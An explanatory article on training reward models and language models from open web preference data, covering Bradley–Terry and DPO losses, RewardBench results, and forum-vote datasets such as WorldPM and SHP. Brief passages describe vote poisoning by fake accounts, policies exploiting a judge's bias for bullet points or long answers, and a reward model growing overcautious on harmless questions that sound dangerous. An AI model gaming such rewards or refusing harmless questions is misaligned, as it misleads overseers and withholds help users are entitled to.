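# Training reward models and language models on open web knowledge and public preference data

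## Preference pairs, reward models and the open sources that supply them

Language models first learn to continue text and are later trained to answer people well. Part of that later training uses comparisons, in which a judge marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preferences and train a separate reward model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model until the reward model gives its answers high scores.

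Comparisons suit questions that have no answer key. Lambert notes in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. But human comparisons are expensive to collect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of $2 to $5 per comparison and recommends a final dataset of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs, so even the smallest costs at least $200,000. The total might be three times that, since the guide also recommends three annotators per pair and doesn't make clear whether the price covers all of them. Lambert puts a typical contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and buyers throw away much of the first batches while they work out what to ask for.

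The web also holds a vast number of judgements that no AI developer paid for. Readers of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, vote answers up and down, and Wikipedia editors correct and undo one another's work. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scaled up an idea from 2021 by turning Stack Exchange votes into roughly 15 million comparisons. At $2 each, the same number of paid judgements would cost $30 million. The saving is worthwhile only if a model learns roughly the same thing from strangers' votes as it would from paid judgements, which is far from obvious.

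### From a comparison to a score

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). Annotators often compare the responses on a scale from "much better" to "much worse", but most trainers keep only which response was preferred.

A reward model gives a response a single score meant to reflect its quality; some researchers call it a preference model. To build one, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer with a layer that outputs one number. Nobody tells the reward model what the number should be. It has only the pairs, and the link between pairs and scores comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

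P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the loss −log P, averaged over all pairs.

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so P is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, P would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would change the two scores much more. If the chosen response instead scored 3 points higher than the rejected one, P would be 0.95 and the loss 0.05, so training on the pair would barely change the scores.

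The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. A score of 4 on a cooking question and a score of 2 on a legal one therefore don't show which answer is better. The model also simplifies human preferences. Lambert objects that preferences drift over time, depend on how the question is put, and can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit their preferences.

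### Using the score

The policy is the language model that training is meant to improve. In RLHF, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely while penalizing the policy for drifting too far from its starting point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective has a known form, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows: it is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that everything sums to one. Here β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Turn that formula around and the reward becomes β times the log of how much more likely the policy makes a response than the starting model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry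 ignores any such term, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ) ] )

where π is the policy's probability for a response and π₀ the starting model's. In words: make the chosen response gain probability relative to the rejected one, measured from where the model began. Only the difference counts, so the loss can fall even while both responses become less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms with almost no tuning.

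Best-of-N is even simpler and doesn't change any model. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This takes N times as much compute to run, but researchers like it as an easy way to test a reward model because it avoids the instabilities of reinforcement learning.

### Four kinds of open source

The sources here are open, meaning anyone can read or download them, and they differ in how much of a preference comparison they already contain.

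Votes and edits come closest to ready-made preference pairs, though people make them for other reasons. Wang and colleagues take a forum post as the prompt, draw two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and mark the higher-scoring one as chosen. An edit can also supply a pair if one assumes that the version the editors kept is better than the one they removed.

Most web pages carry no votes, so a trainer who wants preference pairs from them has to construct the rejected text. One method, which *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) credits to Fan and colleagues, treats the real continuation of a web text as chosen and other continuations in the same training batch as rejected. This requires no annotators, but it depends heavily on how the trainer selects the rejected text, because a reward model that sees only one kind of bad continuation will learn to spot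 that kind.

Reference works such as Wikipedia supply evidence rather than preferences. A program can split each response into factual claims, look each one up, and rank the response with better-supported claims higher. These rankings reflect accuracy but not tone, usefulness or tact.

Published comparison datasets and public logs of people talking to chatbots are also available. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, observe that many reward models are trained on a handful of public datasets. People ranked model-written answers for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, while models both wrote and ranked the answers for UltraFeedback. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset consists of Reddit replies, so it is forum data packaged for easy use.

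Recent work still uses released preference datasets. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs from public datasets and its own data. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF in its final stage of training, but discarded the dataset's preference labels and took every score from an open reward model.

### Label noise, voter bias, contamination and poisoning

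Web data can have at least four different kinds of fault, though people who distrust it tend to call them all "noise". A remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Label noise means that some preference labels are wrong. For example, a reader clicks the wrong arrow, and the incorrect answer enters the dataset as chosen. Shen and colleagues model this noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in randomly selected pairs. Real errors are less evenly spread and may cluster on hard questions, where fewer voters know the answer.

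Voter bias is a consistent tendency to reward something other than what the trainer wants, as when forum readers keep voting for the funnier of two answers to a medical question. Each vote may accurately record what the voter liked, so collecting more votes helps less than it does with random mistakes, which average out over a large number of votes. More votes also make the preference for jokes easier for the reward model to learn.

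Contamination makes a model's test scores less reliable, even if the contaminated data is labeled correctly. For example, a forum thread might quote a mathematics test question along with its solution. If that thread ends up in the training data, the model can later score well on a question it has already seen.

In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately manipulates the data. For example, a company might run fifty accounts that upvote any answer recommending its product, hoping that future models will recommend it too. These votes can look just like voter bias in the data, but an attacker, unlike ordinary voters, can change tactics to get around a filter.

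### What RewardBench measures

A straightforward way to test a reward model is to have it separately score the chosen and rejected responses in pairs with a known winner, then count how often the chosen one scores higher. Guessing gives 50%. Older test sets worked poorly for this because annotators disagreed so much that accuracy topped out at 60 to 70%. To address this, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, whose core is 2,985 pairs covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the rejected responses have a definite fault, such as a bug in a program.

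Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *RewardBench 2*, which has 1,865 prompts. Most have one correct response among four, so guessing gives 25%. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties". The ties domain uses questions with several good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks that a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one without scoring some correct answers much higher than others. About 70% of the prompts come from real, previously unreleased user chats, and the team checked the whole set for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

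### Why accuracy need not carry over to the policy

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well it performs in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick from 16 candidate answers on a range of tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks. This makes sense, since the benchmark more or less tests whether a model can pick the best answer from a list.

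A reward model with a higher benchmark score does not reliably train a better policy. When the same team used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, very weak ones did badly, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers barely helped because they were built from a different base model than the policy was. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine well-regarded reward models label training pairs, trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each set with DPO, and collected 12,190 blind votes from real users on the results. Among these nine, a higher RewardBench score was associated with a *less* popular policy, and four left the model no more popular than it had been before training. Nine models from near the top of a leaderboard are a small and narrow sample, so the negative correlation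 may not mean much, but the lack of a clear positive one is harder to dismiss.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this discrepancy the "proxy gap". Part of the explanation is that accuracy counts only the order of the scores and ignores the distances between them. Imagine a reward model that gives 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 to the three answers a policy usually writes, in the right order, and −1 to gibberish the policy never writes. Its accuracy is perfect, and the policy learns next to nothing from it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training slows down as the spread of scores over the policy's likely answers shrinks. They then built a reward model with 100% accuracy and a small spread, and over the same number of training rounds it improved the policy less than models that ranked the policy's own answers correctly only about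 60 to 66% of the time. (The "truth" in this experiment was itself a strong reward model, a common shortcut in this literature.)

It also matters who wrote the answers in the test. One reward model that Razin and colleagues trained only on ready-made pairs ranked 76% of such pairs correctly, but just 59% of pairs that the policy had written. Reward models with this pattern of accuracy tended to train policies poorly. This is a concern for anyone working with forum data, because people wrote those answers and the policy's output may look quite different.

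A reward model can also reach correct verdicts through unsound reasoning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a verdict. They scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2. The same policy improved steadily when trained with the lower-scoring model and collapsed when trained with the higher-scoring one, although the reward rose in both runs. A check of the written judgements by another AI model found unsound reasoning behind 20% of the lower scorer's correct verdicts and 37% of the higher scorer's. In one example of such reasoning, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives its use of bullet points as the reason. A benchmark counts that verdict as a success, but a policy trained against such a judge has an incentive to produce bullet points.

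Some reward model errors also matter less than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that a wrong score for an answer hardly matters if the policy almost never writes that answer, and that underrating a mediocre answer can even help by keeping the policy from converging on it. They adjusted the accuracy measure to account for these effects and tested it with 13 reward models and four small language models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

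Accuracy can still be useful. When Frick and colleagues measured it on ordinary users' votes between chatbot answers instead of on RewardBench, their evaluation correlated at 0.77 with how much people liked the trained policies. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

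## Preference pairs from forum votes and reverted Wikipedia edits

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a training stage called preference model pretraining, meant to reduce the number of purpose-made human judgements a reward model needs. A language model first trains on millions of preference pairs from public websites, then on the thousands or tens of thousands of pairs that people have judged for the developer. The public pairs came from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and each site needed its own method.

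### From a vote count to a pair

For Stack Exchange, Askell and colleagues gave every answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote total gets −1 instead. For example, suppose a question has three answers. The first has 15 upvotes and the asker accepted it, so it scores log₂(16) + 1 = 5. The second has 7 upvotes and scores log₂(8) = 3. The third has 6 upvotes and scores log₂(7), or about 2.8, which rounds to 3. The first answer can form a pair with either of the others, but the second and third can't form a pair because their scores tie. The team drew two answers with different scores from each question, skipped questions where that was impossible, and got 5.8 million training pairs.

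Because of the logarithm, each extra point takes about twice as many votes. That seems sensible, since a lead of one vote means little when both answers have a hundred. The rounding is cruder, since answers with 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3 and can't form a pair, while answers with 10 and 11 can. The asker's acceptance, which is one person's opinion, counts as much as doubling everyone else's votes.

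On Reddit, a pair consists of two comment threads that are identical except for the last comment, and the thread whose last comment has more upvotes is the chosen one. The team used only about fifty subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that they believed had the best content, including askscience and AskHistorians but also Showerthoughts and mildlyinteresting. They left out AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, because it overlapped with a dataset of moral judgements they planned to use later. After removing deleted comments and bots, they had 1.1 million training pairs.

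Wikipedia's edit history can supply preference pairs without votes. The site keeps every version of every page, and editors often attach a short note explaining a change. Askell and colleagues searched for notes that mentioned reverting "suspected vandalism". They used the vandalised section as the rejected text and the restored section as the chosen text, which gave 1.4 million training pairs. The labels are probably very reliable, since few people would prefer the vandalised version. But the comparisons are easy, so a model can learn to tell vandalism from ordinary encyclopedia prose without learning what makes one honest answer better than another.

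### Good and bad labels transferred better than rankings

Askell and colleagues tried training directly on these pairs, which they call ranked pretraining, but found that another method worked better. They turned each pair into two new ones. The first contains two copies of the chosen answer, one preceded by the word "good" and the other by "bad", and the model has to score the "good" copy higher. The second does the same with the rejected answer, but the model has to score the "bad" copy higher. The model therefore learns to classify each answer as good or bad without ever comparing the two answers directly.

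They tested both methods by fine-tuning on seven small datasets, covering summaries, common-sense endings to short descriptions, and five kinds of ethical judgement. On average, the good/bad labels gave 5% higher accuracy than rankings after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and 2% higher after 5,000.

The result surprised some of the team, though they had a plausible explanation. Suppose Stack Exchange voters would rank five answers A, B, C, D, E, and the developer's judges would rank them A, D, E, C, B. A model that has learned the voters' full ranking has more to unlearn than one that has learned only that A and B are good and D and E are bad.

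To check this, they put 676 two-letter symbols in a random order and trained models to predict which of two symbols came first. They had first pretrained each model on a version of the order scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. The more swaps, the more examples the model needed afterwards, and past a certain number of swaps it did worse than a model with no pretraining. A model that had learned only which symbols were in the top half did about as well as one pretrained on a moderately scrambled order. So good/bad labels work worse than a full ranking when the forum's tastes are close to the developer's, but better when the two are far apart.

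Pretraining on preference pairs with only the preference loss helped when there were very few examples to fine-tune on, but with more examples the model did worse than one that had skipped this stage. Pretraining consistently helped when the model was also trained to predict the chosen text word by word, as in ordinary language-model training, although word prediction alone had no measurable effect. Askell and colleagues suspected that the preference loss alone lets a model rely on trivial features, such as the length of a text, and that predicting the words makes it use the content.

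With these adjustments and 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones.

### Correcting for early comments

A comment posted ten minutes after a question has more time to collect votes than one posted that evening, so a higher score may only show that its author was quick. The 2021 recipe for Reddit had no correction for this. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, by Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford, has a simple one: it keeps a pair only if the comment with the higher score is also the later one. If a noon comment has 40 points and a 6 p.m. comment has 90, the later comment won despite its handicap, and the pair goes in. If the noon comment has the 90, nobody can tell whether it was better or merely earlier, and the pair stays out. (One line of the published selection rules has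 this backwards, but the introduction and the description of the data fields agree on the version given here.)

The dataset holds 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits where people ask questions and expect useful answers, such as askculinary and legaladvice. Each post needs a score of at least 10 and each comment a score of at least 2. The team excluded edited posts and comments by moderators.

The timing rule throws out every pair that the earlier comment won, including those where it deserved to win, so the first comment on a post can almost never appear as the chosen one. The rule also doesn't remove every advantage. In *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, a user called rayhou (2023) pointed out that Reddit shows highly rated comments at the top, where they collect still more votes. The Stanford team agreed, and added that voters also follow the existing score, an effect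 they put at up to 25–32%. They argued that a later comment must have overcome these advantages before it could benefit from them. That seems right for the direction of the preference, but the size of the lead is much less trustworthy.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset picked the preferred comment in 72–73% of held-out pairs, and accuracy on single subreddits ranged from 65% to 80%. The team warned that a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one, for instance when trained on cooking and tested on cars. Stanford NLP's successor dataset, *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange and has 1 to 10 million examples.

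### Comparing three forums

None of this work tested what happens as the amount of vote data grows. There was reason to doubt that more would help. When Shen and colleagues trained reward models on increasingly large samples of four other preference datasets, RewardBench scores often failed to rise and sometimes fell, and 10,000 pairs from one dataset produced a higher score than 140,000 from another.

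Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, studied the question on a much larger scale with WorldPM. To choose a forum, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. Their rule for making pairs was looser than the one from 2021, since any difference in net votes was enough and the asker's acceptance counted as one more upvote. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly, with an existing open reward model, ArmoRM, for comparison.

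| Test | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users' votes (PPE) | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Answers with a known solution (PPE) | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The reward model trained on Stack Exchange beat the one trained on Reddit on all five tests. It also came close to ArmoRM overall and beat it on two of the tests, although it had trained only on Stack Exchange answers. The Reddit model scored 55.1 on chatbot users' votes, barely better than chance. Some of that may be due to how the pairs were made, since Wang and colleagues don't describe a whitelist of subreddits or a correction for posting time. The comparison therefore shows that raw Stack Exchange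 votes work better than raw Reddit votes, but it is weaker evidence of how well a carefully built Reddit dataset could do.

The oddest result in the table is in the mathematics column, where a model trained only on arguments about mathematics did about as well on general chat as one trained on every topic. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. This appears to contradict the Stanford team's warning about cooking and cars, but the two teams measured different things. The Stanford team tried to predict how another community would vote, including its local habits, while the benchmarks in the table mostly ask which answer is more correct or more helpful. A general preference, such as one for careful, complete answers, would transfer well to those benchmarks but might be little use for predicting which joke gets the most votes on a car forum.

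### Does a bigger lead make a better pair?

The Stanford team also disagrees with Wang and colleagues about close votes. It recommends training only on pairs in which one comment has at least twice the other's score, because a few stray votes are less likely to have decided the winner. On cooking questions, a model trained on fewer but clearer pairs was more accurate, including on fairly close test pairs. Askell and colleagues' logarithmic score has a similar but rougher effect.

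Wang and colleagues sorted Stack Exchange pairs by the size of the vote lead and trained a model on each group. They report no significant difference, but "no consistent difference" would be a fairer summary, because the effect of the lead varies by test. On chatbot users' votes, a lead of one or two votes gave 63.1% and a lead of eleven or more gave 62.5%, which supports their conclusion. On RewardBench, the closest pairs gave 79.9% and the other groups 84.2% to 85.5%, which looks like a real disadvantage for close pairs. On RM-Bench the order reverses, from 75.2% for the closest pairs to 71.1% for the widest.

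The measures also differ. Scores of 2 and 1 are close by subtraction but not by ratio, while scores of 101 and 100 are close by both. Since most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than ten upvotes, many pairs with a small lead would probably pass Stanford's test. A trainer with millions of Stack Exchange pairs can reasonably keep those with close scores. Stanford's advice is better supported for Reddit data, especially when the aim is to predict Reddit votes.

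### Fifteen million pairs

Wang and colleagues chose Stack Exchange and collected every usable pair they could find, about 15 million. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair at most once per model. They trained on the preference loss alone and compared answers directly, two choices that had transferred poorly in 2021. (They write that they follow the earlier team's good/bad approach, but by that team's definitions, Wang and colleagues' pairs are rankings.) Their results were still good. The earlier problems may fade with more data and larger models, but nobody has compared the methods at this scale.

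As training went on, the team measured the loss on twelve test sets that fall into three groups.

Adversarial tests contain a polished but flawed answer, such as one with an inserted factual error or a well-written reply to a different question. On these tests, the loss fell as a power law for models of every size, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same fraction.

Six of the tests were objective, meaning that their answers can be checked, as in mathematics, programming and exam questions. The smallest model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the hardest, including graduate-level science questions. The largest model improved on all six. Forum votes evidently contain information about correctness, but extracting it takes a large model, perhaps because a model must be able to recognize correct proofs to learn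 that voters reward them.

Subjective tests are based on which answer people or AI judges prefer. The three tests used votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers, ratings by trained annotators in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and judgments from GPT-4. On all three, the loss soon stopped falling, and in some cases it rose. The 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the one a tenth its size.

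The largest run also showed a sudden drop in training loss after about 12.6 million pairs. The team call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. The drop happened in one run and could have more ordinary causes.

A more serious worry is that the model may remember the posts. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which includes an attempt to predict votes on the mathematics forum, notes that popular posts have more copies on the web. A model that saw them during pretraining could recognise a popular answer without judging its content. The same could easily happen with WorldPM, and it would inflate accuracy on Stack Exchange. Memorisation can't explain the gains on adversarial and objective tests, where most of the answers come from chatbots and were never voted on.

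### The authors' explanation: style

Wang and colleagues think the subjective results are flat because a growing mismatch with the judges on style offsets WorldPM's improvement in judging content. As it trains, they suggest, the model stops giving higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, which many judges still prefer.

The first half of this is well supported. The team split held-out Stack Exchange pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. When voters had preferred the longer one, the model was right 82% of the time from very early in training, and this hardly changed. When they had preferred the shorter one, its accuracy began at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. So the model first learns that longer answers are usually better, which is true on Stack Exchange, and then mostly learns the exceptions. Early on, it relied on length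 even more than the voters did. This is also good evidence for Askell and colleagues' suspicion that a preference loss rewards trivial features first.

For the second half, the team rescored the subjective tests with a statistical control. They fitted a formula that predicts each judge's choice from the difference between the model's scores for the two answers and the difference in the answers' style, measured by length and by the number of lists, headers and bold passages. The style term accounts for judges who simply like long answers, so the model no longer loses marks for ignoring length. With this control, the largest model did beat the 7-billion-parameter one on Chatbot Arena votes, though it remained slightly behind on GPT-4's verdicts. The control's effect also grew with training, as it should if the explanation is right.

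WorldPM also had its models pick the best of 256 answers to each question in two benchmarks, and an AI judge graded the picks. The judge's instructions in Arena Hard are to value concise answers, while those in AlpacaEval are just to choose the best answer from a human point of view. AlpacaEval's raw grades closely followed answer length. The largest model's picks scored highest on AlpacaEval after 0.6 million training pairs, but kept improving on Arena Hard until about 10 million.

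### Does style explain the flat results?

The style control explains why the largest model seemed no better than the middle one, but not why more data failed to help, because the curves stay flat after the adjustment. HelpSteer2 is the clearest case. Style hardly swayed its trained annotators, so the control changes almost nothing there, yet its curve is as flat as the rest. Wang and colleagues say the question of why more data didn't help remains unsolved.

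One rival explanation is that disagreement among judges limits how high models can score on subjective tests, as it did on the test sets before RewardBench. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It cites agreement of 70–80% and compares seven reward models on a new test of everyday subjective questions. All seven scored between 60% and 69%, while their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 59% to 84%.

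But the highest achievable accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes must be higher than WorldPM's results suggest. After fine-tuning, the best WorldPM-based model reached 68.9%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on tens of millions of curated pairs, and they reached 77.3% and 79.8% on the same votes. The two teams' measurements seem comparable, since both tested ArmoRM and got similar scores, 60.2% and 60.6%.

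There are two reasons for caution about those high scores. A third Skywork model, with the same number of parameters and the same training data but built on a different language model, reached only 70.6%. And the model that scored 77.3% was also in the everyday test, where all seven models scored below 70%. Its skill may be specific to Chatbot Arena. The Skywork data come from more than forty public sources, and if some of those contain Arena votes, the model could have learned that site's voting patterns directly.

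The remaining possibility is that Stack Exchange votes contain little of what chatbot users care about. Few people go to a programming forum for a birthday poem or a kind word. Some results in Wang and colleagues' appendix fit this explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.8% on Chatbot Arena votes after training on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs, and 63.1% after training on 2 million. A model of the same size scored 65.5% after training on about 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, a collection of conventional preference data. The difference is modest, and smaller conventional datasets did no better than the Stack Exchange data. Liu and colleagues similarly found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to their training data brought no improvement, while adding curated pairs kept helping, although their figures also average in objective tests.

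The evidence suggests that style hides some real progress and that disagreement among judges limits how much progress can be measured. The simplest explanation for the flat curves is that forum voters and chatbot users share some tastes, and a model learns those within the first few million pairs. This fits the curves better than either style or disagreement does.

### Gains after fine-tuning

Flat results on one kind of test may not matter if training on votes is only a first stage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned WorldPM on three conventional datasets of different sizes and compared it with the same language model fine-tuned without the forum stage. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy without and with that stage, controlling for style. The last row instead shows the win rate of the answers the reward model picked.

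| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
| Polished but flawed answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Chatbot Arena votes (PPE) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |
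| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 53.3 → 55.5 | 56.8 → 59.8 | 57.0 → 55.6 |

The team report these gains as percentages of the starting score, so the 8.5-point improvement in code appears in their paper as 14%. By either measure, votes help a lot when the developer has 7,000 pairs of their own and very little when they have 800,000. A developer who can afford a large conventional dataset might reasonably skip the forum stage.

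The results are weakest on safety. Harmlessness scores rise and fall with no clear pattern, and the largest model got worse on this test as it trained, before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues traced part of the problem to questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as questions about weapons in a video game. With more training, the model became more cautious about answering them. It isn't obvious why training on Stack Exchange votes would cause this.

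Some of the benefit again comes from unlearning a bias toward length. Without the style control, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 scored 63.8% on the polished-but-flawed answers, and the forum stage raised that to 82.4%. With the control, the score rose from 78.9% to 86.6%. More than half of the raw gain therefore came from reducing the model's style bias. That reduction is useful because a policy in training will exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers.

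Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy, so the most useful test is the one in which Wang and colleagues used their reward models to train policies. They fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Qwen's private preference data, one with the forum stage and one without, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. On Qwen's own tests, which an AI judge grades, the forum stage added 7.9 points in code, 5.0 in following instructions and 4.6 in creative writing, but only 2.3 in mathematics and 1.1 in open questions. The gains on public benchmarks were smaller, at 2.1 points on Arena Hard and 0.1 on AlpacaEval. The paper's summary mentions gains of 4% to 8%, but only three of the five in-house results fall in that range. The creative writing result is interesting because the task is subjective and accuracy tests would have predicted little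 improvement.

The improvements in code and mathematics may matter less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues point out that developers now check most such answers automatically, by running the code or comparing the result with a known solution, so they don't need a reward model for them. Subjective questions still require reward models, and the team expects better annotation to help more with these than additional votes.

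### Later work

Researchers still train on votes in 2026, though some use far fewer of them. *LLUMI* (2026) trained a model to write supportive replies to people who post in Reddit's mental health communities, first on highly rated comments and then with DPO on 4,390 pairs. Some pairs match a higher-voted comment with a lower-voted one from the same thread. In others, the chosen reply is one of the two best human comments and the rejected one comes from the model itself. Reddit votes fit this audience much better than Stack Exchange votes would, since the voters belong to the community that the model is meant to help. But because the machine-written reply is always rejected in the second kind of pair, the model may learn to sound like a Redditor whether or not that makes it more supportive.

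Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used no votes in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, although several of them had also worked on WorldPM. They collected responses from a large pool of language models and trained a reward model to recognise which responses came from the same one. Each training example pairs a prompt with two responses by model A and one by model B, and the reward model must score the A–A match above the A–B match. This stage uses no human judgments. They then trained the reward model on a small set of human rankings to teach it which differences matter.

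The resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points on preference tests. However, it scores each answer by comparing it with a reference answer that someone has to supply, while WorldPM uses only the question and the response. The result is a strong argument against using votes when a developer already has good reference answers, but without them the smaller model isn't really an alternative to WorldPM.

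## Preference pairs from web text without votes

Trainers can get preference pairs from ordinary web pages by comparing a page's real continuation with continuations from other pages. They can also have a language model answer a question that a page addresses, then use the page to judge the answers.

### Real continuations against mismatched ones

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, split mathematical web text into chunks of 1,536 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The first 512 tokens of each chunk are the prompt, and the other 1,024 are the response. For each prompt, the chosen response is the one from the same chunk, and the rejected responses are those from all the other chunks in the training batch. If a prompt breaks off partway through a problem about the diagonal of a room, the chosen response is the text that follows it,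 and one of the rejected responses might come from a forum thread about optics.

For a batch of B chunks with prompts pᵢ and continuations rᵢ, the loss is

L_BT = (1/B) Σᵢ (1/(B−1)) Σ_{j≠i} −log σ( s(pᵢ, rᵢ) − s(pᵢ, rⱼ) )

where s is the reward model's score. This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over every mismatched continuation. Fan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores, which they call score centring:

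L_centre = average over i of [ s(pᵢ, rᵢ)² + (1/(B−1)) Σ_{j≠i} s(pᵢ, rⱼ)² ]

The total is L_BT + c · L_centre, with c set to 0.01.

In a batch of 32, each prompt has 31 wrong continuations, which makes 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. A batch of 8 has only 56. The whole training budget was 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 chunks according to Hugging Face's *reward-scaling* page, where the team released the data. One pass yields about 217,000 comparisons in batches of 32 and about 49,000 in batches of 8. These comparisons are less useful than the same number of ordinary preference pairs because they reuse the same 7,000 texts. Larger batches also require more computation, since the model has to score every prompt with every continuation in the batch.

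### Gains on RewardBench 2

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had the largest gains, 7.7 points overall and 16.1 in mathematics. The project page for *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* also reports results from changing one part of the recipe at a time. The table gives the gains in points.

| Recipe | Mathematics | Safety | Other domains | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
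| Batch of 16 instead of 32 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batch of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Lower-quality corpus (InfiMM-WebMath instead of FineMath) | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| No score penalty | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |

Batch size and the position of the cut matter most. Fan and colleagues think that cutting inside a sentence makes the wrong continuations harder to tell from the right one. It might instead make them easier to tell apart, since half a sentence is a strong clue to what comes next. In either case, the model has to attend to the exact place where the opening text and the continuation meet.

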